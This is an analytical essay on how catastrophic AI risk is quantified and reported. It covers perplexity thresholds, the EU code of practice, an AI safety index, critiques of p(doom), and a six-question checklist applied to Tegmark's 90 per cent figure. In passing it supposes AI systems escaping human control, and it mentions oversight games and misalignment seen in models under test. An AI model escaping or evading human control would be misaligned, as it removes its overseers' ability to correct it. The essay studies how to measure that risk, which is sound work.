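$$\text{log-perplexity} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P(\text{token}_i \mid \text{earlier tokens})$$

Lower perplexity means better prediction. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's internal data and GPT-4 about 0.91. At about 0.76, a model began to solve open mathematics problems, and Pachocki expects further large changes between 0.68 and 0.70. Under his proposal, developers would stop at an agreed value until they could monitor AI behaviour better. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published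 on 30 November, describes the company's decision to publish its own perplexity figures as a step towards a shared measure.

Perplexity's great advantage is that a company can measure it. Pachocki himself acknowledges that developers use different data and that step-by-step reasoning makes a model more capable without changing its score. Perplexity also measures capability rather than risk, so nobody can say how much the chance of losing control rises when the score falls from 0.76 to 0.70.

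### What the EU and an outside index ask for

European rules do not require companies to publish a percentage either. Signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI are asked to estimate the probability and severity of harm from each systemic risk, but they may express the estimate in words such as "unlikely", as a score or as a range of numbers. They send their full model reports to the European Commission's AI Office, so a signatory could have given officials a number that the public has not seen.

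The Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded, is pushing companies to quantify risk. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company scored higher than a D+ on existential safety.

None of the index's 37 indicators specifically covers publishing a probability of losing control. The nearest is "risk analysis and evaluation", one of four in the safety frameworks section, where grades ran from B- for Anthropic to F for DeepSeek and Mistral. But the index recommends that Anthropic replace its qualitative thresholds with "quantitative and risk-tied ones", and that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta make theirs measurable. Stuart Russell, one of the seven graders, has proposed his own numerical limit,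 so the index's call for numbers is not independent of the campaign for them. The companies' published documents do, however, support the finding that numbers are often missing.

### The dispute over a single figure

A published number exposes a company's assumptions only if the company also publishes the calculation behind it. Critics can dispute Carlsmith's 5 per cent step by step only because he published his premises. Supporters of publishing a number argue that it exposes a company's assumptions, which is a good argument for publishing the whole calculation, including the number.

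They also argue that numbers allow comparison, which is true only if the companies measure the same thing. Suppose one company claims a 1 per cent risk per model and releases six models a year, while another claims 4 per cent a year. The first company looks safer, but if its risks are independent, they come to 5.9 per cent a year. Readers could not have worked this out from "low" and "very low", so numbers are still more useful than words here if the units are given.

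In October 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor reposted their essay against such estimates under the title *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*. In a new introduction, they say the main effect of p(doom) is to launder vague intuitions "through a facade of quantification". They want officials to recognise that no validated method lies behind these figures, but they do not accuse forecasters of trying to mislead or ask safety advocates to stop using probabilities. The political scientist hegemon takes much the same position in *We’re all going to die?*, warning of an "illusion of precision" but accepting a percentage as long as everyone understands it as subjective confidence.

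Better reasoning would not necessarily make the figures agree. A comment under *Unprecedented catastrophes have non-canonical probabilities* argues that even a reasoner with unlimited computing power has to start from some prior weighting of possible worlds. If no evidence yet distinguishes those worlds, two perfect reasoners with different priors can keep disagreeing. Someone who accepts this can still ask each reasoner to publish its prior.

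The other complaint is that a single figure draws attention away from particular routes to harm. *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, a 2026 essay in Breakthrough Journal, argues that people should instead examine the actual pathways to disaster and the mathematics behind "seemingly precise" claims about them. Its two authors say they have no special knowledge of AI, and have spent much of their careers arguing with environmentalists about catastrophe. Their best example is a 2025 study by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, which set aside nuclear war as a route to extinction because there are too few warheads to kill everyone. Such a war could still kill billions, and a company that published only a probability of extinction would leave out that risk.

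The essay is less persuasive where it plays down misalignment on the grounds that every well-known incident involved models in training or under test. That is somewhat reassuring about the products now on sale, but Tegmark is asking about future systems, and a failure under test is one of the few kinds of evidence anyone could have about them before release.

### When a developer grades itself

A company that calculates its own Compton constant also chooses the method. It could truthfully report a 48 per cent chance of escape by picking Debate from the four oversight games, or 91 per cent by picking Wargames.

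The size of this effect is easy to estimate in a simple case. Suppose that a developer has four ways of estimating the same risk. Each is right on average on a scale of powers of ten, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of one power of ten. The lowest of four such results is on average 1.03 standard deviations below the truth, so a developer who always publishes the lowest understates the risk by a factor of

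$$10^{1.03} \approx 11$$

Everyone in the company could be honest about each calculation and the published figure would still be an order of magnitude too small.

Companies also have incentives to emphasize the danger. GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won’t* argues that AI companies benefit from making their models sound all-powerful, especially before they sell shares to the public. A company also has reason to include warnings in its prospectus, since investors may sue over a risk it left out. Nearly a third of Anthropic's 335-page filing is about risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, and it mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Such a warning protects the company without committing it to a figure. A published probability could delay a release if it exceeded a limit, so companies probably face more pressure to lower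 that figure than to raise it.

Outsiders can reduce that pressure by choosing the method before anyone sees a result, or by requiring the company to publish the result of every method it tried. An evaluator who sees only the finished report, as METR did in October, has no good way to learn which methods the company dropped.

### Ranges, separate figures and clocks

For a one-off event, a range of probabilities is less informative than people expect, though it seems more honest than a single number. Suppose a forecaster thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 20 per cent. Her credence is the average, 10.5 per cent, and she should bet on that figure. The range shows how far new evidence might move her.

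Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, wants policymakers to have tools that do not require a probability at all. He wrote the brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, and in its summary CSET recommends a pair of measures called belief and plausibility, which officials can get by asking two simple questions. In the standard mathematics, an analyst divides a total weight of 1 into three parts: m(X) for evidence that the catastrophe X will happen, m(not X) for evidence that it will not, and the rest for what the evidence leaves open. Then

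$$\text{belief}(X) = m(X), \qquad \text{plausibility}(X) = 1 - m(\text{not } X)$$

If an analyst assigns a weight of 0.02 for catastrophe and 0.38 against it, and leaves 0.60 open, belief is 2 per cent and plausibility is 62 per cent. An analyst with plentiful evidence might give 10 per cent for both. Either analyst could report a single credence of 10 per cent, but readers can distinguish them if they publish both belief and plausibility. The drawback is that a company can quote the 2 per cent and a campaigner the 62, and an official with a limit of 5 per cent still has to decide which figure to use.

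Separate figures for each route to harm are more useful for choosing what to do, and they lose little. If a company gives 2 per cent for escape, 1 per cent for a biological attack and 0.5 per cent for a cyberattack, all for the same period, the chance of at least one must satisfy

$$\max_i p_i \;\le\; P(\text{at least one}) \;\le\; \sum_i p_i$$

and so lies between 2 and 3.5 per cent. Anyone who needs a total can have one, and everyone else can see that escape deserves the most attention. Anthropic already does something like this in words, with separate findings on misalignment, chemical and biological weapons, AI research and cyberattacks. Routes that nobody has thought of still need an allowance.

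Dividing the risk by size also helps. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, describes a new project, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI forecasters estimate the chance of disasters ranging from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives to the loss of a tenth of humanity. They put the chance of AI killing about a billion people below 0.5 per cent by 2030 and below 5 per cent by 2050. People will find out whether the forecasts for the smallest disasters were any good, but nobody can check the forecasts for the largest in time to use the answer. Harford thinks we might well learn something about the larger risks from the smaller losses.

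The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* has published a Doomsday Clock since 1947. It began at seven minutes to midnight, and in January 2025 the *Bulletin* set it at 89 seconds. That is almost five times closer, but the risk of catastrophe has not necessarily risen fivefold, because a second on the clock does not correspond to any amount of probability. Readers can tell from the clock that the people who set it are more worried than they were, but not whether a risk is above a limit. Anthropic's move from "very low" to "low" has the same weakness unless the words stand for known ranges.

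### Six questions for a published figure

A reader can judge a new figure by asking six questions. What event does it cover? What must happen first for the figure to apply, and which safeguards does it include? Is the probability per system, per year or by some date? How did someone calculate it? How much does it allow for the method being wrong? Who did the work, and who checked it?

The order matters because a figure without an event, a condition and a unit cannot be compared with a limit or with another company's figure, so there is little point in checking anything else. If those three are clear but the method is missing, the figure is somebody's credence, and only as reliable as that person's judgement. A company could answer nearly all of this in three sentences: "If we release this model with its present safeguards, we put the chance that it permanently escapes human control within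 12 months at 0.2 per cent. Three-quarters of that is an allowance for errors in our method. An outside evaluator chose the method and has published the other results."

Here are the answers for Tegmark's 90 per cent.

| Question | The 90 per cent claim |
|---|---|
| Event | An existential threat, in The Guardian. PC Gamer has AI posing "its own threat", and gcoleman86 has escape from human control, at above 90 per cent |
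| Condition | Someone builds a highly advanced AI; no mention of safeguards |
| Unit | None: no period, and no number of systems |
| Method | Calculations "akin to" Compton's, which neither news article explains |
| Error allowance | None reported |
| Who calculated it | Tegmark, who campaigns for a pause in building powerful AI; no report of an outside check |

The claim fails at the first question because readers have seen nearly the same number given for three different events. It also has no unit, so even an official who trusted it completely could not compare it with Russell's yearly limit. These flaws don't show that 90 per cent is wrong. Tegmark has thought about the subject for years, and the figure is fair evidence that he expects things to go badly. He could make it much more useful by publishing the calculation, as he has asked the companies to do.
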